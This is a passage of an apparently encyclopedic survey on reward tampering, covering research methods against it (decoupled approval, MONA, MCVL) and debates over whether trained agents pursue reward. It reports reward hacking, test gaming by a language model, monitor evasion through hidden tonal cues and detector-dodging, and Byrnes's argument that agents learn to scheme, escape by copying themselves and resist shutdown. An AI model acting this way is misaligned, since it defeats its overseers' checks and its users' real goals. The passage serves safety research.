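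The hosts also asked whether other capable agents could keep watch. Cohen thinks that they would have the same motive, and that the most advanced agent could offer to secure everyone's reward in return for their silence. His argument assumes that the watchers also want control of their rewards, so it would not apply to watchers whose design breaks one of the first four assumptions.

The most basic objection came from the researcher Alex Turner, who argues that reward determines which behaviour survives training and need not be something the trained agent wants. Cohen replies that to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, an agent has to work out during each game what counts as success. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of its goal, and it could then interfere with that observation. The reply is strongest for agents that have to discover their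 task as they go. Cohen concedes that an agent could learn to do a narrow task well without reasoning about what it needs to achieve.

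## Training methods that remove the incentive to tamper

Most of the designs so far assume an agent that plans perfectly, or at least one that can run its reward function on imagined states. Since 2019, researchers have also modified ordinary training algorithms to remove the incentive to tamper, and tested the modified algorithms on agents that could tamper.

### One value function for each goal

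Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran an early test in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (2019). They used a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which words on the floor specify what earns reward, and the agent can push the words around. At first diamonds earn reward, as the designer wants. But the grid holds more rocks than diamonds, so an agent can earn more by pushing the reward word first and then collecting rocks.

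A model-free agent doesn't predict future states, so it can't score them with its current reward function. This agent instead learned two value functions, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds. At each step it followed whichever one the words currently specified. While it followed the diamond values, it had no reason to push the reward word, because doing so would not bring in more diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper and received more observed reward, but the agent with two value functions was much better at collecting diamonds.

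Like any TI-ignoring agent, the second agent would start collecting rocks if it pushed the word by accident.

The method needs a list of possible goals and a separate, reliable count for each. These are easy to provide with two kinds of object, but a reward function that is a large neural network has no short list of alternatives. An agent could also still gain by making the counter register diamonds that do not exist. Everitt and colleagues expected most model-based algorithms to be fairly easy to convert to current-reward-function optimisation, and model-free ones to be harder.

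### A simulator without a reward channel

In most simulators the reward goes straight from the program to the learning algorithm, so no agent can interfere with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes this direct channel. Two blocks in its three-dimensional world store the feedback, and the agent receives the distance between them along one axis.

At each step, a program writes the new number by moving the offset block. If the agent shifts this block, the reading is wrong only until the next write. Shifting the other block, the base block, corrupts every later reading, because the program places the offset block relative to the base block's original position. For example, if the base block should be at 0 and the agent pushes it to −10, a true reward of 1 reads as 11.

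Kumar and colleagues meant the platform as a unit test. Before using an agent design where tampering is possible, a designer can check whether the agent learns to move the blocks.

### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, ran this test on several algorithms, including two of their own. Their method replaces rewards with *approval*, a supervisor's rating of an action that accounts for the action's long-term consequences. The agent can therefore ignore all later ratings (γ = 0) and simply choose the action with the highest expected rating.

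The method also applies the idea of decoupled feedback. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first, a, and asks the supervisor about the second, k. The policy-gradient version then makes the update

θ ← θ + η d ∇ log π(k|s)

where d is the approval that arrives. An ordinary learner would ask about the action it took, so k and a would be the same.

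Suppose that tampering adds an amount c to whatever number arrives, and that c depends on the action taken but not on the question. If δ(s,k) is the true approval, then d = δ(s,k) + c, and the average update (leaving out η) is

E[ δ(s,k) ∇ log π(k|s) ] + E[c] × E[ ∇ log π(k|s) ]

The second part splits into a product because the agent sampled k independently of a. Its last factor is always zero:

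E[ ∇ log π(k|s) ] = Σₖ π(k|s) ∇ log π(k|s) = Σₖ ∇π(k|s) = ∇1 = 0

The last steps hold because the probabilities always add up to 1. So on average, the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from untampered feedback, and tampering only adds noise.

Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for picking up an apple and 0 for throwing a block, and that throwing a block adds 10 to the reading. If the agent does each half the time, an ordinary approval learner receives 1 after picking up the apple and 10 after throwing the block, so it learns to throw. With decoupling, throwing adds an average of 5 to the readings for both actions, whichever one the question is about. The average reading is then 1 + 5 = 6 for questions about the apple and 0 + 5 = 5 for questions about throwing. This difference of 1 stays the same however often the agent throws.

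Q-learning needs a further correction because its policy changes during training. Suppose the agent throws 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second. Most of its questions about throwing fall in the first half, when it also throws most often. As a result, 82% of questions about throwing coincide with a throw, compared with 18% of questions about the apple. Throwing then seems to be worth 8.2 and the apple 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, even though the action asked about and the action taken were independent at every step. The correction makes each update larger when the question was unlikely, which evens out the two halves.

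Uesato and colleagues checked this in a two-state problem, training 100 agents from random starting values. With the correction, 98 preferred the right action on more than 80% of steps. Without it, 15 did, and without decoupling, none did.

The main test was a REALab task in which the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple, worth 10, is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode.

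| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards straight from the simulator | 6% | 14.8 |

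The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate, but most of the improvement over standard training came from short-sighted learning with approval, without decoupling. Agents trained this way threw a block when they came across one on the way to an apple, but they did not go looking for blocks. The figures are averages over only two training runs per method.

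The detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering, and it caught every case of tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval depends on a supervisor who can judge the long-term consequences of actions, including actions that nobody took. In the experiments, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards. The proof also fails if an action can raise the ratings for questions about itself, for instance by persuading the supervisor that such actions are good. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about tampering too strong for many real settings.

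### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Later work kept the approval and the short sight but dropped the second action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied this to language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards that actually follow. To train a policy this way, a designer can cut each episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run a standard policy-gradient algorithm on the pieces.

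In the workroom, cleaning earns 1 point now and pressing the switch earns 0. An overseer who sees no use in the switch will not approve of pressing it, so the robot cleans. The 3 points per step that would follow a press do not affect this choice. The overseer does not need to know that the switch is an exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with causal influence diagrams. An ordinary agent may gain by influencing any later state or reward, whereas a MONA agent may gain only by influencing the next state and the reward and approval for its current action. It can therefore still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA addresses *multi-step* reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later reward, and leaves *single-step* hacking to other methods.

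They tested it in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Under MONA it learned to sort the list. Its observed reward was lower than with ordinary training, but it did better on separate, high-quality tests. The result held across ten runs of each method. (The prompts told the model to be a bad programmer, since it could otherwise solve most of the problems before training.)

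In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With +1 for a rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, the best possible average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than this, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone if the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

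The monitor's penalty had little effect. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. MONA's benefit here came mostly from not passing the reward for the decision back to the summary.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports a hacking rate in the released results of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0% for MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. This suggests that short-sighted training does more than make the exploit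 hard to discover.

### What MONA costs

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer in the loan task with a frozen copy of the model, which read each summary and made the decision, and they used the resulting score as approval. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality in its decisions. Hacking returned because each step again earned credit for its real consequences.

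The ban on outcomes also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included Move 37, which experts at first took for a blunder. Human overseers would not have approved of that move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. MONA can still do better than imitation. If the approval equals the value function of an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the action that the value function rates highest at each step. If the approval were a perfect forecast of future observed reward, the agent would maximize that reward, including through any available exploits.

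A designer can also let the agent optimise over several steps before approval takes over. In Camera Dropbox, this helped when the approval was noisy, but longer horizons brought the exploit back. The size of a single step matters too, because in the programming task the model could still cheat within one step by writing code that listed the expected answers to the tests.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still notice and patch most reward hacking. They intended the method for agents whose strategies people could no longer evaluate.

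Such agents would need a good overseer. The Camera Dropbox experiments had calculated approval from a policy that already did the task correctly, while *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* tested approval models learned from data. In short pilot runs, the agent trained with the best of these models did not hack the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal approval.

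### Checking an experience before learning from it

An agent that considers only the next step loses much of the benefit of planning ahead. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, let the agent keep its long horizon but control which experiences it learns from. Their method, MCVL, applies the earlier idea of current-reward-function optimisation. The agent treats each new experience as a possible change to its values and uses its current values to judge the change.

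The agent has a Q-function and a reward model, which it trains to predict observed rewards. After each action, it does the following:

1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the experience and learns as usual.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of itself. One copy trains further on the stored experience. The other does the same amount of training with the new experience added to every batch.
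3. It simulates both copies' policies from the same starting states and scores them with its present reward model and Q-function, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The score for a simulated run of n steps is

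G = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ,aₙ)

where each r̂ is a reward predicted by the reward model. In one of the gridworlds, for example, each copy trained for 5,000 updates, and the agent scored it on 20 simulated runs of 30 steps.

Suppose the workroom robot first learned its job with the switch disconnected, so its reward model predicts 0 for idling. Someone then connects the switch, and the robot presses it by chance and receives 3. The mismatch with the prediction triggers the check. The copy that ignores this experience keeps cleaning and scores about 10. The copy that trains on it learns to press the switch and idle, which the frozen reward model scores at about 0. The robot therefore discards the experience, whereas plain Q-learning would have used it to raise the value of the second state.

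For the underlying model-free learner, Opryshko and colleagues used a deep Q-network in the gridworlds and TD3, a related algorithm for continuous movements, for simulated robots. But the check around the learner is model-based, because it needs a transition model to simulate what each copy would do. It also predicts how the agent's own behaviour would change if it learned from the experience, which most planners leave out.

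The copies of the policy need time to diverge before they are compared. When the researchers compared the policy before and after a single update, the check was unreliable because one update rarely changes behaviour. By the time behaviour does change, the Q-function and reward model already assign high value to the exploit.

### The 2ε guarantee

If each copy's score is within ε of its policy's true return under the intended reward, the difference between the two scores is wrong by at most 2ε. So the agent rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε compared with training without it, and never rejects one that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.

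If the transition model is exact and the agent averages over enough simulated runs, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × (largest reward-model error) + γⁿ × (largest Q-function error)

With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, as in the gridworlds, this is about 15.7 times the first error plus 0.21 times the second. If the reward model's error is at most 0.05 and the Q-function's is at most 1, ε is about 1. The guarantee then covers any experience that would lose the agent more than 2 points, out of a possible 20 when rewards cannot exceed 1.

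The difficulty is the word "never", because the errors include those in the states that the exploit leads to, and the reward model may not have been trained on those states. The bound also applies to only one experience at a time, so small losses could add up over many admitted experiences.

### Seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ten training runs (seeds) for each.

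| Task | What the designer wants | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell at the bottom pays 5, but returning to it moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without a forbidden short cut | The short cut costs nothing when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Water the tomatoes | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring in diamonds and no rocks | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to 10 |
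| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 frames pays 50 |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot walk forward | Hard impacts at speed trigger a false bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run | Running fast with the front close to the ground triggers a false bonus |

The ordinary learners exploited the flaws. In all seven tests, MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as an "Oracle", the same learner trained on the true reward. MCVL accepted every experience in a version of Box Moving where collecting the 5 points did not interfere with the task, so it was not rejecting rewards just because they were surprising. A simpler rule that discarded all surprising rewards never reached the best performance.

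The agent needs starting data that contain no exploits, because otherwise its reward model cannot distinguish an exploit from progress. The researchers built safe versions of the gridworlds, without the flaw, and trained the agent there first. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for every run to succeed. Without those steps, the method did no better than plain Q-learning. The robots' starting data came from random movements, which were suitable because they almost never triggered the false bonuses. This approach would not work for an exploit that random movements often trigger.

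With such data, an even simpler method often works. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training, removed the check and let the agent learn from the frozen model's rewards. This agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks, so the results in those five mainly support having a trustworthy reward model. The check clearly mattered in Absent Supervisor, where the agent without it took the forbidden shortcut and did worse than the worst Oracle run in nine runs out of ten. In one Ant run, the agent without the check also found and exploited errors in the frozen reward model.

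They also compared MCVL with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for straying from a base policy, using the policy from the initial training as the base. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank the Oracle's policy above both the base policy and the exploit, but did not train agents with the penalty. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength did so for any run, because the Oracle's policy was itself too far from the base. In Absent Supervisor, some strength worked for 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they measured distance and derived the policies.

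The extra training and simulation slowed learning on the robots by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2. The check was also sensitive to irrelevant changes. It became less reliable when the only difference was ten supervisors on the screen instead of one, because the reward model had not been trained on such images and predicted badly.

### The tomato garden

Tomato Watering is the only gridworld where the exploit corrupts the agent's observations. If the transition model predicts what the agent will *see* at the bucket, the simulated future is full of watered tomatoes. The frozen reward model then scores that future highly, and the experience passes the check.

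MCVL avoided the exploit only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where their body is. The theory predicts this result for an agent that judges futures by its current reward function, since doing so protects the function but not its inputs. An agent that instead had to learn its transition model from its own observations might learn the illusion as well. The researchers tried a learned transition model only in Box Moving, where it worked, but nothing in that task deceives the agent.

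The check also cannot remove an exploit that the agent already values. If the CoastRunners agent learned from the start that hitting targets is good, a policy of circling the lagoon would score well and pass. The check may also make a mistaken reward model harder to correct. Suppose an agent has learned that rocks are good, and the user starts giving it −1 for each rock. The copy that learns from this would collect fewer rocks, the frozen reward model would give it a lower score, and the agent would reject the correction. Like the TI-considering agent, this agent would protect a wrong reward function, so a designer would need a way to switch the check off to correct it.

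## Whether trained agents come to pursue reward itself

Removing an agent's incentive to tamper matters most if trained agents pursue reward itself. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that most of them will not. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without getting the reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward explicitly, because the definition is about its choices.

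An agent can game its specification without being a reward optimiser. The CoastRunners agent earned points by hitting targets and never had to choose between the two, so its behaviour does not show which it was pursuing.

### Turner's argument

The argument starts from what reward does in a policy-gradient update, which is to change how likely the agent is to repeat what it just did. Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends and enjoys it. Learning strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "it will be fun to see my friends" or "the shop is nearby". These thoughts are not about reward. The most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimiser is to be motivated by reward already, so that learning strengthens that motive. (Turner later added that reward can also build new patterns, but that these tend to extend what the network already has.)

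Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot works out what the button does. The robot can predict that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again. That is a reason to press the button only if the robot already wants to be updated in this way, but its training has strengthened computations about rubbish instead.

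A robot that wants rubbish put away has a reason to avoid pressing its reward button, because doing so would train it to press the button and leave the rubbish. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the argument, remarks that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone else from changing its values. The robot would then be seeking control rather than reward, but its owner would still lose the button.

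One objection is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should produce policies that aim at reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

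This reply works only when doing the task is what earns reward, and with a flawed reward that isn't always so. Suppose a robot trains on 100 tasks. On 95 of them it earns 1 point for cleaning, but on the other 5 it earns the point only for hiding the dirt.

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always clean | 95 |
| Clean, but hide the dirt when the sensor is a cheap one (as on those 5 tasks) | 100 |
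| Do whatever will bring reward | 100 |

Training favours the second and third policies over the first, but does not favour either of those two over the other. A flawed reward therefore selects against agents that care only about the task, but an agent can earn the full reward through habit, without pursuing reward itself.

Varied training may favour the third policy, because an agent would need a separate habit for each new kind of flaw, while a single motive covers them all. Turner acknowledges a similar possibility, that many different tasks could each reinforce thoughts about reward, while the computations specific to one task are reinforced only on that task.

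Another objection comes from convergence theorems such as the one for Q-learning. Turner answers that a real agent that explored as thoroughly as these theorems require would soon destroy itself, and that if they applied to people, learning would eventually force everyone to cross the world to take cocaine. An agent that presses its reward button by accident early in training may well learn to press it again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do to the agent. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the designer taking this precaution.

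Turner also concludes that designers should ask which behaviour each reward will strengthen, instead of looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise. Reward shaping already works this way, since it gives small rewards for intermediate steps that the designer does not value for their own sake.

The argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner expected similar conclusions for many model-based agents, though not for AIXI, and suggested that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation is search at run time.

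### Searching for reward

The writer Gwern Branwen disputes that the argument extends to planners. Branwen and Turner discussed AlphaZero, DeepMind's predecessor to MuZero, which searches in a similar way but is given the rules of its games. Turner thinks the network that evaluates positions may have learned to value something that merely accompanied winning, such as capturing pieces, so the whole system need not be optimising reward.

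Branwen replies that search corrects such errors. As the tree grows, more branches reach the end of the game, where the program can use the real result instead of the network's estimate. Such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because that makes victory safer and the reward depends only on victory. Branwen regards the network as a store of results that search would otherwise have to work out. Turner would agree if most of the optimisation came from searching on the reward itself, but does not think that is true of AlphaZero.

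The workroom robot shows how search depth matters. Suppose its value function was trained only on experience of cleaning, so it assigns 10 to the workroom and 0 to the state beyond the switch. But its reward model was trained on another robot's records and correctly predicts 3 points per step beyond the switch.

| Steps searched | Value of pressing | Value of cleaning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
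| 1 | 0 | 10 | Clean |
| 3 | 5.1 | 10 | Clean |
| 5 | 9.3 | 10 | Clean |
| 6 | 11.1 | 10 | Press |
| 20 | 23.4 | 10 | Press |

With a search of six steps or more, the robot presses the switch even though its value function assigns no positive value to the second state. But this depends on the reward model. If the model had learned that reward comes from removing dirt, it would predict 0 reward beyond the switch, and no amount of search would make the robot press it. Search can correct a value function only according to the rewards the model predicts.

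AlphaZero is also a poor test of Turner's definition. Its simulated games contain a board but not the computer that records the reward, so winning and being rewarded are the same event. Its sacrifices show that it prefers winning to capturing pieces, but not whether it would prefer reward to winning.

Seth Herd, whose neuroscience research concerned dopamine and decisions, grants that Turner may be right about some systems, but not about the capable agents that people worry about. He expects those agents to predict the outcomes of their actions and choose by expected reward, as he thinks people do for important decisions. Many people say they would refuse Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that offers a lifetime of ideal but simulated experiences. This seems to be a counterexample, but Herd thinks people refuse because they estimate future reward badly. The thought of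 abandoning their families is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasures they would have in the machine. On his account, an agent that added up its future rewards more accurately would be more likely to accept.

Herd offers this as theory and cites no experiment that tests it. It would be hard to test, because any refusal could count as a miscalculation. But Herd gets some support from Turner's own guess that most people who were not very hungry would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza.

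In standard reinforcement learning, reward both corrects the agent's estimates and defines what the agent is trying to get. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that in people, the brain's reward signal has only the first role. The signal is evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind is trying to obtain, much as the light reaching the eye is evidence about how far away an object is. Someone who knows that a signal is artificial can discount it, as one discounts an optical illusion. A rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because it would only be misleading itself.

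The proposal still requires mostly accurate signals. If the hidden quantity is healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar, the agent learns the wrong thing. The proposal also does not establish that ordinary training produces such agents. De Font-Reaulx points out that the usual temporal-difference update can learn the hidden quantity if the signal is right on average. The same update is therefore consistent with both accounts, so knowing the learning rule is not enough to determine what the agent pursues.

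### Planning with a learned value function

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies reinforcement learning in the brain, takes a position between Turner's and Herd's. He expects powerful agents to be model-based planners that judge plans with a learned value function. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares the learning process to a simple-minded demon that edits the agent's desires whenever a reward differs from what the agent expected. The demon understands neither the world nor the desires, so it works by rules of thumb. The resulting agent plans ahead but does not necessarily pursue reward.

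Addictive drugs are the main example in Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). The brain's reward function would score taking the drug highly, but a person who has never taken it may judge the plan bad and act on that judgement. Some people even change their own rewards, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant.

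The protection lasts only until the person tries the drug, because the value function then updates. Byrnes calls staying away from such experiences "deliberate incomplete exploration". Byrnes also expects that unlimited exploration of a finite world would make the value function an accurate predictor of reward, and that the agent would then want only reward. Byrnes and Herd therefore disagree mainly about whether a capable agent would let itself explore that much.

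Byrnes distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, which is a desire for more reward, other things being equal, from a *strong wireheading drive*, which is a desire for reward and nothing else. He thinks nearly all people have at most the weak kind and expects the same of agents that learn in a similar way, because an agent that discovers a signal late gives that signal little credit for rewards the agent can already predict.

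Psychologists call this effect *blocking*, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule quantifies it. The rule adds up the predictions of all the cues present, subtracts the total from the actual reward, and uses the resulting error to update each cue. If sweets already predict a reward of 1 when the signal is added, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the signal gains no value. If both cues had been new and learned at the same rate, each would have ended up with a value of 0.5.

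Blocking is weaker when the earlier cue is unreliable. If sweets brought a reward only four times in five, prediction errors would continue, and a cue that accompanied every reward and nothing else would gradually take over the value. Only the signal's late arrival would then protect the agent. The protection also depends on the order of learning, because an agent that knew about its reward signal before training could give it credit from the beginning.

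In a discussion of the drug example, Byrnes describes an agent that receives reward when someone presses a red button on the wall. The agent would probably come to want the button pressed, and would seize the button if it could. It would not necessarily want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire, even if it understood the wiring, because this would destroy the thing it valued. A commenter called this balance delicate, arguing that a dull agent might be satisfied with a video of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and an even cleverer one would short-circuit the wire. Byrnes answered that the agent would lose interest in the video because no reward follows it, and that understanding how cocaine works does not make people crave it.

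The agent that seizes the button is probably not a reward optimiser by Turner's definition. Its owner still has a serious problem, because the agent gets the button pressed whether or not it does its work.

### Learning not to get caught

Byrnes raises a separate concern that applies even if the agent does not want reward. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Almost all reward functions in use are behaviourist, including those that rate a language model's text. Such a function can penalise only the lies it detects, so in effect it penalises getting caught.

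Suppose an agent has 100 chances to break a rule, and its supervisor would catch it on 90 of them. The agent gains 1 point for each violation that nobody notices and loses 10 points for each one the supervisor catches.

| Policy | Total |
|---|---|
| Always obey | 0 |
| Always break the rule | −890 |
| Break the rule only when nobody will notice | 10 |

If the supervisor caught 99 violations, the last policy would still earn 1 point. Better supervision reduces what that policy earns and makes it harder to learn, but obeying never earns more unless supervision is perfect.

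Byrnes expects this lesson to generalise to *scheming*, which means appearing cooperative while looking for a chance to do something much worse. For instance, an agent might secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and computing power. Those resources would help with almost any aim, including writing a good scientific paper.

One proposed defence is to set traps, giving the agent fake opportunities to misbehave and penalising it when it takes them. Byrnes compares such an agent to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes and has learned which ones fail, but still wants to leave. Another hope is that agents will learn "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody is looking". Byrnes doubts that simplicity will be enough, since value functions already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts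 in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

Byrnes admits that the argument is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the highest-scoring policy. An agent that has never escaped has never been rewarded for it, so the conclusion depends on how the agent generalises from smaller violations. Byrnes would like reward functions that also respond to what is happening inside the agent, as he thinks human social instincts do, but he has no working design.

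### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton are more optimistic about reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict a new generation of agents that become superhuman mainly by learning from their own experience instead of human data. The agents' rewards would come from measurable quantities such as profit, exam results, heart rate or energy use. Silver and Sutton suggest that pursuing even one such signal very effectively might require broad intelligence.

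To let users steer these agents, they propose a reward function that is itself a neural network. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user is. The agent optimises the measured signals, while the system around it optimises the user's feedback. On a podcast, Silver applied this to the story of an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He said a system with this kind of reward would register people's distress and switch to a different combination of signals, but added that much research remained before anyone could be sure this was safe.

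In his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents like these, but disagrees that the proposal would control them. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and stop anyone from switching the agent off. If feedback is part of the reward, the agent could force people to give it good feedback. Adjusting how the reward signals are combined does not help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

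Designers currently deal with such failures by turning the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well, and profitably, until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

Whether Silver's remedy works depends on how the agent treats future changes to its reward. A TI-ignoring agent would accept the new combination. An agent that maximizes the total of the ratings it expects to receive would have a reason to control the people who give them. Silver and Sutton's published outline does not specify which kind of agent they mean.

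Byrnes's reply also contains some tension. The step-counter examples describe an agent that maximises its reward function, while the drug example describes one whose values differ from what that function rewards. Byrnes treats these as two separate ways to fail. The two errors could in theory cancel out, but he sees no reason to expect that.

### What a general agent must know

The scope of Turner's argument and Byrnes's account both depend on a distinction between model-free and model-based agents. That distinction is clear for learning algorithms but less so for the agents they produce. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of many-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however it was trained.

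Their environment is an MDP without a reward function. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as "repair the machine in these steps, or find an engineer". The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. Suppose that on every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can query its policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

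√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

In the proof, the agent chooses between two outcomes. Suppose an action opens a jammed door 30% of the time. The agent's first move commits it either to at most k successes in the next 100 attempts or to more than k. An optimal agent picks "more than k" when k is 29 or less, and "at most k" when k is 30 or more. An observer can infer the 30% success rate from the value of k at which the agent's choice changes.

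With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a bug appears once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 101 is nearly five times the bug's true probability, so the agent may not have learned about it. The theorem also excludes short-sighted agents, because an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

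Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act randomly and to environments the agent cannot fully observe. The extended result also requires the agent to succeed at far fewer goals. For random agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices reveal nothing.

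These theorems weaken one reason to expect a model-free learner to leave the switch alone, namely that it could not know what the switch did. If the environment includes the reward process, a sufficiently general agent may know how to tamper with it before ever trying.

These proofs do not show that a trained agent would pursue reward itself. They take the goal as an input, and the same agent pursues whichever goal it receives. The model recovered from its policy describes transitions and contains no reward. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Turner's example already assumed that the robot understood its button, and he argued that this understanding would not give it a motive to press the button.

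### Where a language model belongs

A language model trained with PPO or GRPO is model-free in how it is updated, but not necessarily in how it chooses what to write.

| System | How reward trains it | What it uses when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | Updates stored values | The stored values |
| MuZero | Trains predictions of reward, value and promising moves | A search over those predictions |
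| DreamerV3 | Trains a reward predictor and critic, which then train the actor | The actor, without search |
| Language model with GRPO | Makes sampled text more or less likely | The network, often after written reasoning |

In its written reasoning, a language model can describe several plans, predict their results and choose one. This resembles the run-time search that Turner considered decisive. But MuZero's search adds up numbers from a reward predictor, while a language model usually has no such component to consult. It judges a plan by whatever its training has made it favour. Language models are therefore closer to Byrnes's planner than to Herd's, except that they have no separate value function that a designer could point to. (PPO does train one, but uses it to calculate updates, not to choose words.)

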